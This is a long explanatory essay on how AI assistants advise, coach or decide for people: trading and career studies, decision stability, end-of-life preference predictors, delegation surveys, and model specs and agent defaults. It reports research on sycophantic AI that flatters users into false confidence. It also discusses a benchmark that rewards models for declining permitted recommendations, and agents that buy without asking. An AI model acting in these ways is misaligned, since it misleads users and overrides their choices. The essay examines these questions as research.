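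The coach in the negotiation experiment worked much like a forcing function because players had to compose their own offer before they saw its comments. This prevented blind acceptance, but the AI's advice was mostly good, so players who stuck to their first answer often did worse. Dykstra and colleagues' participants were similarly reluctant to let Pat choose when their own earlier pick still stood. People who have already decided may resist good advice as well as bad.

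Whether a forcing function helps therefore depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose a person gains $10 by accepting good advice, loses $10 by accepting bad advice, and neither gains nor loses by ignoring advice. Suppose also that having to answer first makes people reject half of the bad advice and a fifth of the good advice that they would otherwise have accepted. The table shows the effect over 100 recommendations.

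| Good recommendations | Losses avoided | Gains missed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $200 | $120 | +$80 |
| 90 | $50 | $180 | −$130 |

With these numbers, the forcing function is worthwhile only if fewer than about 71 of the 100 recommendations are good, even before counting the extra effort. As machines improve, the case for making people answer first on every choice gets weaker, though it remains stronger where mistakes have serious consequences or the person needs the practice.

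A gentler method is to put criticism next to the advice. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied this with 24 people who used AI to draw up shortlists from a spreadsheet, as you might to choose job applicants to interview. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the entries. For some participants, each suggestion came with a "provocation", one or two sentences about its risks, biases or limitations. If the AI suggested ranking applicants by years of experience, for example, the provocation might warn that this penalises people who took time off to raise children.

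Drosos and colleagues conclude that provocations can prompt people to think critically about the task and their own thinking. They had too few participants to measure reliably whether the shortlists improved, but they could describe how people experienced the provocations. That experience depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much people knew about it, how responsible they felt, and whether they could act on the criticism. A recruiter might therefore welcome a provocation when she has a week to choose, but resent it when she is almost out of time.

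Provocations also avoid two problems that Nepal and colleagues found in the career chatbot. The chatbot hardly ever challenged people, though it was meant to, and it waited for them to answer. Drosos and colleagues' software attached a criticism to every suggestion, which users could read and move on from without replying. Drosos and colleagues wrote these criticisms as plain warnings, without a chatbot personality, because earlier research had shown that a personality can change how people respond. Nepal and colleagues suggest a similar approach for career chatbots, using a separate model only to raise one counterargument per session.

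### Why the results differ

These studies cover different stages of a decision, and they also differ in what was at stake and how the researchers judged success.

| Study | Stage of the decision | What was at stake | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishbane and colleagues | Understanding what to do | Possible arrest | Attendance in court |
| Zhu and colleagues | Choosing and carrying out trades | A bonus of a few dollars | Gains in the game |
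| Nepal and colleagues | Working out a career goal | The person's own career | Self-reported commitment and doubt |
| Schimpf and colleagues | Setting goals for the next month | The person's own work | Self-reported progress |
| Tarvirdians and colleagues | Weighing a major decision | The person's own life | Word use and ratings of the coach |
| Drosos and colleagues | Choosing criteria for a shortlist | A task in a study | Descriptions of the experience |

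The delegate's success at trading is compatible with the coach's usefulness for personal decisions. The trading game had a correct measure of success, and the AI did better on it than people did. A delegate could likewise book the cheapest flight, but it couldn't pick a career for someone who hadn't decided whether money or free time matters more. Zhu and colleagues contrast their game with research on note-taking, where people did best with moderate AI help because the point of the task was to do the thinking.

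The two career trials are harder to reconcile, since the chatbot made people slightly less committed in one and made no difference in the other. The trials may have involved different kinds of commitment. Schimpf and colleagues' participants could set three goals for a single month, such as finishing a course. Soh and colleagues' participants had to choose one career goal on the first day and build on it for the rest of the programme. A coach who expects an answer may help someone carry out a plan she has already accepted, but unsettle someone still choosing between plans.

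The measures also differed. A person can make progress on this month's goals while becoming less sure about her career, for example by taking an accounting course and finding it dull. The chatbots ran on different models with different instructions. The effects in the career-reflection trial were so small that Schimpf and colleagues' trial might have missed effects of the same size.

None of these studies gave people an advisor for a major personal decision, even though the advisor was the most popular assistant in the trading game and some Reflecti-Mate users asked for advice. Researchers could recruit people with two job offers and randomly give each person a written list of questions, a coach that asks the same questions, or an advisor that asks them and then recommends a job. If people with the advisor chose no better than people with the list, the advisor would have saved them some effort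 at most.

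## How could anyone tell whether the machine reached the choice the person would have made?

To find out whether an advisor helps people pick the better of two job offers, researchers would have to know which offer each person would pick after careful thought, and they can't observe that. Developers usually train their algorithms instead on records of what people click, buy and sign up for.

### Why behaviour is a poor guide to wishes

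An algorithm trained on people's behaviour learns their mistakes as well as their wishes. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a smart pantry that reorders whatever its owner eats. The owner loves Doritos but has little self-control, so he used to buy only a few small bags. He empties every bag, so the pantry orders bigger ones, and he ends up eating far more than he wants to. An inversion problem is the task of working out a person's state of mind from their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to sonar, where calculating distance from an echo requires knowing how sound travels in water.

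Suppose Daniel shops online late at night, when he is tired. The table shows what he does with every 100 gadgets and every 100 books the shop offers him.

| | Bought | Still glad of a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Gadgets | 30 | 6 |
| Books | 10 | 9 |

A program trained to predict purchases will show him gadgets, because he buys three times as many gadgets as books, but one that predicted which purchases he would be glad he made would show him books. Ten more years of purchase data would only strengthen the first program's prediction that he will buy gadgets.

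Sometimes the records don't contain the answer. A worker who saves too little and a colleague who saves too much can have identical payroll records, and no one could tell which is which by collecting more payroll data.

Kleinberg and colleagues also cite an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues (2022). The algorithm that ranks posts placed those by friends of another race lower in American users' feeds, though users told researchers they valued these posts about as much as those by friends of their own race. The algorithm that suggests new friends, which learns from more deliberate choices, did not show this pattern. Records of experts' judgments have similar flaws. Radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift, but Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no developer who had allowed for tiredness when training a program on radiologists' diagnoses.

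Ludwig and colleagues suggest using small surveys to correct large data sets. Daniel's shop could ask 500 customers a week later which purchases they would make again. If it learned that people often regret gadgets bought at night, it could apply that to similar customers. This would help, although people may give the answer that makes them look sensible. Ludwig and colleagues add that psychologists would have to make their theories much more exact. A developer who knows only that tired people buy too much can't tell how many of Daniel's 30 gadgets to disregard.

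People can also explain what they want. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model people's past reviews of books and other products. It recommended further products about as well as a standard system trained on around a million ratings and other interactions. Reviews often include the reason for a choice, which clicks don't record. But the researchers scored both systems on how well they predicted people's actual choices, so a system still got credit for predicting a purchase the person regretted.

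### Testing whether a choice is stable

Ludwig and colleagues propose testing the choice itself for "decision stability", which they describe as an imperfect measure. If people have reached reflective equilibrium, meaning the choice they would make after careful thought, other framings and arguments shouldn't change their minds.

They only sketch the test, but a company could run it on an assistant that helps employees choose between four health plans. It randomly gives 1,000 employees the assistant and another 1,000 a plain table of the plans. After everyone has chosen, the test has four steps:

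1. The company randomly splits each group in half.
2. One half simply chooses again, which shows how often people change their minds for no particular reason.
3. The other half first sees the costs in a different form, such as per year instead of per month, along with the best honest case for each plan they turned down. Then they choose again.
4. The company counts how many people in each half switched plans.

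The results might look like this:

| | Switched when simply asked again | Switched after new framings and arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 25 of 500 (5%) | 70 of 500 (14%) | 9 points |
| Plain table | 30 of 500 (6%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | 18 points |

The framings and arguments changed the minds of 9 percent of the assistant's users and 18 percent of the others. If the assistant made no difference, groups of this size would differ by more than about 6 points less than one time in twenty, so the 9-point gap is evidence that the assistant's users made more settled choices. The company should set that threshold and write the arguments before it sees any results.

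A larger trial could test framings and arguments separately. Showing costs as yearly figures adds no new information, so it shouldn't change the mind of anyone who has thought the choice through. An argument might include something the person had overlooked. In that case, switching is sensible, and the assistant should have raised the point earlier.

Researchers can also use what they know about common errors to identify choices that were probably less considered. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has just seen a dozen positive cases in a row. People tend to expect such runs to end, so the doctor's next diagnosis is probably less considered than one made after a mix of positive and negative cases.

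In a simulation, Nagaraj had AI agents choose between a practical and a luxury car. He designed one agent to be tempted by the luxury car against its own values. General advice about practicality didn't change its choice, but a prompt to reflect and choose again did. Nagaraj could tell that the agent had reached its considered choice only because he had decided in advance what that choice was. The prompt also appeared only after an agent chose the luxury car, so it could hardly have led an agent away from the practical one.

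### When stability misleads

A choice can survive the test even when the person holds to it for bad reasons. An employee may keep her health plan because she never changes her mind. Researchers could ask which plan she would want if hers stopped covering a drug she takes every day. If she chose the plan for good reasons, she should be willing to switch.

Another employee may keep his plan only because the assistant recommended it. To detect this, researchers could randomly assign people to read identically worded arguments against their plan, either as the assistant's view or on a printed page. If many more people switch when the arguments come from the assistant, they are probably following the assistant more than the arguments. The employee may be right to trust the assistant, but keeping the plan for that reason isn't evidence that it suits him.

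Persuasion is harder to detect, because a persuaded person can give reasons for the choice. To test for it, the assistant could start by making an honest case for one plan to a random half of its users and an equally honest case for another plan to the rest. Both halves have the same needs on average, so they should end up with about the same mix of plans. If most people in each half choose the plan they heard about first and then stick with it, the stability test has mainly measured how persuasive the assistant is.

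But an unstable choice may be harmless. If two plans suit someone equally well, she loses nothing by switching. To test this, researchers could offer her a $5 discount on one plan and later on the other. If she takes whichever plan is cheaper, the two are nearly equal for her. If she still can't decide when one plan costs $200 less, she probably hasn't worked out what matters to her and needs more help.

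The test could also give people new doubts, as the career chatbot may have done by repeatedly asking for a decision. That is a good reason to run the test on a small sample, as Ludwig and colleagues suggest.

### How flattery makes a weak choice look endorsed

Language models tend to take the user's side, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. In their experiments with 2,405 people, flattering responses to a personal conflict left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise than unflattering responses did. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), also reports that the flattering model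 mentioned the other person's perspective less often and that people trusted it more.

The same process can make a weak choice look like one the person endorses. Daniel mentions that he is leaning towards the cheapest health plan, the assistant lists the advantages of cheap plans, and he becomes more certain. If a researcher later asks whether he stands by his choice, he says yes and can explain why.

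An assistant can mislead someone without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose the rule is that the numbers rise, and someone guesses that they rise by two. Examples such as 6, 8, 10 fit both rules, so they make the person more confident without revealing the mistake. Batista and Griffiths found that AI that chose examples to fit people's guesses made them more confident and less likely to discover the rule. Random examples of the true rule worked better because some of them contradicted the guess.

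A larger experiment found that ordinary flattery did less harm than most experts expected. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after a short chat with an ordinary AI, or after a chat with one that the researchers had told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

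The ordinary AI was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it closed about a fifth of the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the gap would widen. It probably narrowed because people learned something from the 38 percent of considerations that did not support their leaning. Participants also made smaller errors on tasks with a right answer.

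With the more flattering AI, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 percent and the gap was about the same as with no chat. People became more certain than with the ordinary AI, but their accuracy seemed to improve less, though the difference in accuracy was not always statistically significant. A confident user may therefore not have been well advised. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) likewise found that people's confidence rose by about the same amount whether they had talked to a flattering AI or an objective one.

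These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared flattering AI with unflattering AI and asked about conflicts in which people's pride was at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann included people who had no AI, and most of their tasks involved a few dollars or a hypothetical choice. Both teams found that content matters more than tone. In ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, a co-author of Cheng's says that making the delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference. Removing only the compliments will therefore probably not solve the problem.

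It also isn't always good for people's choices to move closer together. Two people who lean towards giving a stranger different amounts may really want different things, and an AI that gave both the same arguments could pull them towards its own view. Conlon and Schwardmann could check accuracy only on the tasks with right answers.

Developers can test an assistant for flattery before anyone uses it. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) describes tests in which a relative asks an AI about a patient's care. The medical facts stay the same, but the relative sometimes asks neutrally, sometimes wants the better treatment and sometimes wants the worse one. A health-plan company could similarly submit one employee's details four times, saying each time that the employee is leaning towards a different plan. If the assistant recommends whichever plan the employee is leaning towards, users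 have very little reason to rely on its agreement.

### Does later regret count?

A stability test takes place within days or weeks of the choice, so it can't detect the regret Nagaraj worries about, which may come decades later. Ludwig and colleagues exclude such regret by definition, even when it comes from a change in what the person wants.

They are right to ignore luck, since winning the lottery doesn't make buying the ticket wise. But they themselves rely on later regret to support the claim that people save too little, citing a survey by Börsch-Supan and colleagues (2023) in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier in life. If later regret doesn't count against a choice, it is hard to see why these answers matter.

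The two positions are compatible if older people's regret is information for younger people. Nora can't know at 35 how she will feel at 70, but she can find out how most 70-year-olds feel. If her assistant never mentioned how they feel, her choice wasn't fully considered, however stable it was.

The same applies to changes in taste. People tend to assume that they will keep wanting what they want today. For example, Ludwig and colleagues cite research showing that people are too likely to buy convertibles on hot days. A considered choice should allow for changes that most people go through, but it can't allow for one that nobody could have foreseen, such as a banker's sudden wish at 50 to become a priest. There may then be no neutral way to choose between the earlier verdict and the later one. Nagaraj calls for a rule that balances people's considered preferences against predictable errors,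 but doesn't propose one.

Regret can mislead too. A 70-year-old who wishes she had saved more has already taken the holidays she would have had to give up. A fairer test is whether she would make the same choice again, facing the same trade-off and knowing only what she knew then, though few people can forget how things turned out.

Researchers could still learn from regret by comparing groups. Suppose a company randomly gives half of its workers a pension assistant and, ten years later, asks all of them how much they regret their choice. Market crashes and illnesses should affect both halves about equally, so a clear difference in regret would probably come from the assistant, though not necessarily from the quality of the choices. If Nagaraj is right that people regret a choice less when they own the process, workers who left the reasoning to the assistant could regret an equally good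 pension more.

### When the person can't reflect at all

An unconscious patient can't take a stability test. Relatives often have to decide about treatment, and under a standard called substituted judgment they try to choose what the patient would have chosen.

Relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would choose. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that even close relatives are rarely right more than 68 percent of the time, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance. According to *I Wish I Knew*, relatives who have discussed the patient's wishes in advance are less likely to say that they don't know, but they may not be significantly more accurate.

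In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed predicting patients' wishes by computer. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and link their answers to characteristics such as age, religion and education. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a more personal version that uses a language model trained on material by or about the individual patient. They have not yet completed a prototype.

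In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to build a simpler predictor of whether someone would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped. They tested three versions, using demographic data, the kind of data found in health records, and richer information about the person's preferences. The best was right 70.6 percent of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The comparison with partners is more informative than the one with the 68 percent figure because it covers the same people and the same question.

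A prediction counts as right here if it matched what a person said in a survey. The accuracy figure needs a comparison, because if 65 percent of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would be right 65 percent of the time. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, whereas a patient might think it much worse to die for lack of treatment than to receive treatment they didn't want, or the reverse.

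A person may not have thought carefully about the survey answer either, so the inversion problem applies here too. Many people have never considered what resuscitation involves. Medical records have a different weakness. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* points out that they partly reflect the hospital's view and often leave out the wishes of marginalised patients.

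Wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Suppose a program matches 70 percent of people's survey answers, and 30 percent of people would give the opposite answer by the time they fell ill. If the changes have nothing to do with the program's errors, it will be right about the later wish only 58 percent of the time:

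0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Even a program that matched every survey answer would be right only 70 percent of the time. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) studied 15 people who trained an AI agent to plan their care. Their preferences about lifestyle stayed the same across five medical scenarios, but their preferences about the goals of care, and about trade-offs involving pain and cost, varied more. A person may sensibly want different care with a different prognosis, so this variation isn't necessarily a sign of confusion. But a predictor has to account for how someone's wishes depend on the situation.

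Nobody can fully check a prediction about a real patient. Earp and colleagues note that the patient may die, or may recover but no longer want what they wanted before the illness. They recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. Such tests are a reasonable substitute, but they can't show how well a predictor works for patients whose illness has changed what they want.

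People may not follow even a correct prediction of what a patient would choose. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports a survey of 5,965 people who read about seriously ill patients and recommended what the patients' representatives should choose. When a patient had asked in writing for life-sustaining treatment, participants recommended it 66 percent of the time if the patient didn't have dementia and 41 percent if they did. Better predictions wouldn't have helped, because participants already knew what the patient had asked for.

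In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) is unnecessary when a patient has left clear evidence of their wishes, and unhelpful otherwise because it has nothing personal to work from. The argument is weaker for patients who left clues scattered across thousands of messages, too many for a relative to read in time. But a language model could fill the gaps with common opinions written in the patient's style, and relatives might mistake the style for evidence of what the patient wanted.

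Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that avoids much of this difficulty. While a person is still well, the model could draft a statement of their wishes for them to correct and approve. They might approve it without much thought, as users of coding agents often do, so the draft should come with questions about the model's least certain predictions and an explanation of what each treatment involves. The family could then rely on the patient's own answers.

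## Who should set the amount?

A patient who corrects a model's draft of her wishes while she is well also decides how far the model may later be used to represent them. Few people make such an arrangement for everyday choices. They use an assistant with settings its developer chose, and may change a few. A legislature could also set limits for everyone. Individuals, developers and legislatures all need some idea of what people want to hand over to a machine.

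### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Answers ranged from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), with "a moderate amount" in the middle.

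| Area of life | Average amount wanted (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Professional work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Apart from mental health, the averages for each area differ by less than half a point, but individual people differ much more. In personal finance, 17.0 percent of answers were that the AI should do everything and 18.7 percent that it should do nothing. Across all the tasks, the most common answer was "a lot", at 25.8 percent, so a developer who gave everyone that much help with every task would match only about a quarter of the answers.

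Trust in the AI was the best predictor of how much of the task people wanted it to do. People who trusted it one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less. Income, politics and general attitude to AI did not clearly predict what people wanted once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for such views about the particular task. A developer would therefore do better to ask people about the task than to guess from their background or general attitudes.

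Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to hand over the work but keep the final say. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but get approval before confirming any. But people explicitly asked to review, approve or decide in only 8.8 percent of the 2,156 written answers that the researchers could classify. They asked the AI to help in 66.2 percent and to carry out the task in 48.0 percent, and many asked for both. The 8.8 percent figure may understate the wish for control, because the question was about how the AI should do the task and some people may have taken the final say for granted. The experiments in which people paid to keep a decision are better evidence that the wish is common.

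People also want to do much of their paid work themselves. Wheeler and colleagues summarise a study by Shao and colleagues (2025) of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an AI agent, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. The workers could still be right, because the experts were judging what the task required, while a bookkeeper may also care about keeping the job and keeping it interesting.

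People's survey answers may differ from what they do. According to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*, more than 10 million people use Muse, Meta's personal agent, and shopping is one of its main features, but DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from AI agents. Reluctance may be one reason, but the agents are also new and some large shops block them. People may also keep less control than they say they want, since many users of Claude Code seem to approve its requests without much care.

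The sample was also unusually friendly to AI, with about 62 percent of participants having a positive attitude towards it, and they were rating an imaginary agent that could already do the whole job. So the survey is better evidence of how much people disagree than of how much the public as a whole would delegate.

### Choosing not to choose

Some people want to hand over a whole decision, including the final say. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped popularize nudges, defended that choice in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014). He pointed out that people may decline to choose because they are busy, know too little, or don't trust their own judgment. An employer who insists that they choose anyway, because choosing is good for them, is overriding their wishes, which is paternalistic even if the employer sees it as respect for freedom.

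The woman with four health plans could meet this kind of paternalism on her employer's website. If the site won't let her continue until she picks a plan, she loses an evening she would rather spend on something else. If it also has a button marked "choose for me", the site asks her to choose but doesn't force her to. Sunstein didn't object to the second design and didn't think the first was always wrong. By his usual test, whether the first was wrong depended mainly on the burdens of deciding and of making mistakes, but also on what people learn by choosing.

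The argument covers only paternalism, where someone forces choices on people for their own good. It doesn't apply to a company that requires Susan, the recruiter, to read the applications herself because the applicants deserve it, or to a friend who refuses to pick the restaurant because they don't feel like it.

The case is harder when someone wants to delegate because of a mistake. Suppose Daniel lets a free website choose his electricity supplier because he believes it compares every supplier, but it lists only those that pay it. In *On Liberty*, Mill allowed an official to hold back a man who was about to cross an unsafe bridge, if there was no time to warn him, because the man didn't want to fall into the river. There is time to warn Daniel, so a warning is enough. If he reads it and still doesn't want to make the effort to compare suppliers himself, forcing him to would be what Sunstein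 objected to.

Mistakes about oneself are harder to correct. Daniel might let a delegate choose between two jobs because he thinks he has nothing to add, although in the earlier example his own knowledge made the result thousands of dollars better. An assistant could ask him whether he knows anything about the jobs that it doesn't. It shouldn't refuse to help on the grounds that no reasonable person would delegate such a decision. Anyone who thinks people ought to choose for themselves could call every wish to delegate a mistake, so a wish should count as mistaken only if Daniel himself could recognise the mistake once somebody pointed it out.

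Delegating can also make it harder to choose later, as with the nurse's budgeting. Mill thought that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. Letting a skill lapse gives up far less. People often do this, as when an adult quits playing the piano, and nobody stops them. Telling the nurse that her guesses are getting worse and offering her a week without the app would respect both her wish and her future self.

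The case for insisting that people do their own reasoning is stronger when they have never had the skill. A nineteen-year-old who has never planned a month's spending can't know what she would give up by letting a machine do it, so her parents or her school could reasonably make her do it herself a few times first.

People can also become stuck with a tool for reasons unrelated to skill. If the app holds five years of the nurse's records and she can't export them, she may keep using it even though she budgets as well as ever. A right to export the records would help her, but making her practise budgeting wouldn't.

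### Choice engines and the opt-out

In *Brave New World*, Sunstein (2025) has since argued for "choice engines", which use AI to help people choose. They make up for missing information and for biases that lead people to make choices that leave them worse off later, as when someone buys a cheap car and then spends far more on fuel. Because people care about different things, a choice engine should fit its advice to the person and leave them free to ignore it. Sunstein thinks the law could authorise such engines or even require them.

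In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) makes the same case in terms of political philosophy. Mill and the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek argued for freedom of choice partly on the grounds that people know their own situation better than any official does. A choice engine with detailed information about a person can improve their choices while leaving them free to choose. But Sunstein warns that a self-interested company could use such an engine to exploit people's biases, and that the engine itself could be biased or deceptive, so he wants legal safeguards.

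The Cosmos Institute, which promotes AI that supports human autonomy, thinks the honest version is dangerous too. Its *Brave New Nudge* describes a woman who eats sensibly all day and loses control at ten in the evening. At that hour, an engine rearranges the menu, without removing any dishes, so that she is more likely to order what she would want if she were thinking clearly. But the engine is right so often that overruling it begins to feel arrogant, and eventually she stops wanting to. If the same happens with her cars, investments and medical care, she will still be free to opt out, but after ten years she may no longer have the judgment to know when she should.

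The objection is partly a prediction that people who delegate will lose the ability to judge what they want, and nobody has shown that they do. The woman may also use the engine only for food and keep making her other decisions herself.

Its other part doesn't depend on any loss of skill. Cosmos Institute asks who decides what counts as a bias. Ice cream at ten in the evening could be a lapse of self-control or the best moment of her day, and the engine has to classify it as one or the other before it can rearrange anything. That classification then affects what she eats, which may affect what she comes to like. After a few years, the engine's picture of her could be accurate because she has changed to match it.

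An opt-out gives little protection against this, because she would have to notice that the engine had misjudged her. Sunstein could fairly reply that menus already steer people, and that a restaurant that lists its most profitable dish first cares much less about what the diner would want on reflection. That is a good argument for preferring an honest engine to the restaurant's menu, but it doesn't show that the engine should decide what to correct. The woman could decide that herself, for example by asking for help with late snacks on weekdays but not at weekends, and the engine would only hold her to the standard she had set.

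### The rules that developers write for their models

Developers already have written rules about how far a model should follow its own view of what someone really wants. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of the five is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI sets the outer limits, companies that build products on its models make their own rules within those limits, and users direct the work within both.

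Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the Model Spec that is close to Daniel's choice between two jobs. When GPT helps someone compare job offers, it may use priorities that the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. This is much like Zeiser's suggestion that software should show its values, and reading the assumptions takes Daniel only a few seconds.

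The rules also cover cases where a user seems likely to regret a decision. According to the main passage, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, GPT should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think again. It can raise these points before, say, the user sends an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

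That limits what Ludwig and colleagues propose. Even if a model could predict Daniel's considered choice perfectly, it would have to give him the reasons and wait for his answer. The rule makes sense while nobody can check such predictions. If they became very reliable, the rule would require people to make an effort only to keep control, and some would rather not. They could still tell GPT in advance to decide for them.

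Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on rules and more on character and virtue, as thezvi notes. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. People may rely on Claude, but it matters whether they would endorse that reliance if they thought about it. Someone who asks for a working program may not want to learn to code, while someone else may be asking for help in order to learn.

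This applies the idea of a considered choice to the delegation itself. Would the person, after careful thought, want to leave this decision to a machine? That is a good question, but neither Claude nor a researcher can observe the answer, so in practice Claude has to ask people or rely on what they tell it.

Neither company asks its model to turn away a user who wants a job recommendation, but a model scores higher on the *HumanAgencyBench* tests if it declines. Sunstein's argument implies that a model that declines for the user's own good is being paternalistic. The model would do better to recommend a job, say what the recommendation depends on, and leave it to Daniel to decide whether to accept the offer.

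The rules are harder to write when a person wants different things at different times. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked GPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. GPT should ask whether he wants to make an exception, and order the cake if he does. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that if he orders cupcakes for his child's class, GPT shouldn't ask.

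thezvi thinks that people should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. He has a point, because a rule that the user can cancel with one word is weak at exactly the moment it is for. The user could choose a delay instead, so that any exception took effect the next morning. But a strict lock would be dangerous for someone with diabetes who needed sugar immediately, so even a person who wants to be bound needs a way out for emergencies.

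OpenAI sets tighter limits when GPT acts for someone. Before GPT books a business trip to London, it should agree with the user on a budget ($4,000 in the example) and a deadline. It may not exceed either, even if that would be in the user's interest. In another example from Clubic, a user tells GPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, and GPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

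These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### What personal agents do without asking

People who use a personal agent are affected more directly by its default permissions. OpenAI's Dots went on sale in September 2026. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that they start with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, and that users can add their own. A Dot also does research in the background without being asked. During this research, it can read the user's connected apps but can't send messages or change anything. In testing, one Dot found that its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the user approved it.

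In November 2026, OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that requires the user to confirm every purchase with a fingerprint or a face scan. Meta's Muse works similarly, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). By default, then, both agents are advisors when they shop. They may find, compare and choose a product, but they can't pay for it without the user's confirmation.

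A fingerprint proves that someone agreed to a purchase, but not that they read what they were agreeing to. A man who scans his finger twenty times a day may be as inattentive as a programmer on the fiftieth request. Engadget notes that each approval also creates a record that could help settle disputes. The record protects users against purchases they never approved, but it may also make it harder for them to complain about one they approved without looking.

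The defaults leave some gaps for users to fill. A Dot can also pay with a card saved on a shop's website, so Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends a single spending rule that covers every payment method. The rule should make clear that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy. Someone who mentions having $100 for a coffee maker may not want the agent to order one. The article also suggests letting the agent draft emails but not send them, and telling it that approval of one message doesn't cover the next. These rules are sensible, but users have to know to set them before anything goes wrong.

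The defaults are already moving towards more delegation. In a conference interview reported in Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's products for businesses, said that users had criticised the cautious early settings of its assistant Dots because it kept asking for permission, and that the company would adjust them. OpenAI also plans to let people approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits or conditions for particular products, according to Financial Express. This could easily be an improvement, because a person who sets one careful limit on groceries may have more real control than one who approves each item.

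### What the provider gains

The company that adjusts these settings also has money at stake. Chaco Prensa points out that OpenAI sells computing, and an agent that looks for ways to help without being asked uses more of it. It adds that purchases could become a source of income. OpenAI doesn't yet take a share of what people buy through ChatGPT Wallet, but Engadget expects it to.

People may not pay much for delegation directly, which makes other sources of income more attractive to providers. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people would pay a median of $5 a month for an automated version of a task, and about 30 percent of the answers were zero.

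Even a small commission would change which settings earn an agent the most. Suppose an agent finds 100 items that its users might like, each priced at $50, and earns 3 percent on every sale. If it asks first, users buy 70 of them. If it buys without asking and allows returns, users keep 95, because returning a parcel is a nuisance. The 25 extra purchases are items that users would have declined if asked, and each leaves its buyer $20 worse off.

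| | Agent asks first | Agent buys, user can return |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases that users keep | 70 | 95 |
| Provider's commission | $105 | $142.50 |
| Users' loss from unwanted purchases | $0 | $500 |
| Users' time spent answering | $17 | $0 |

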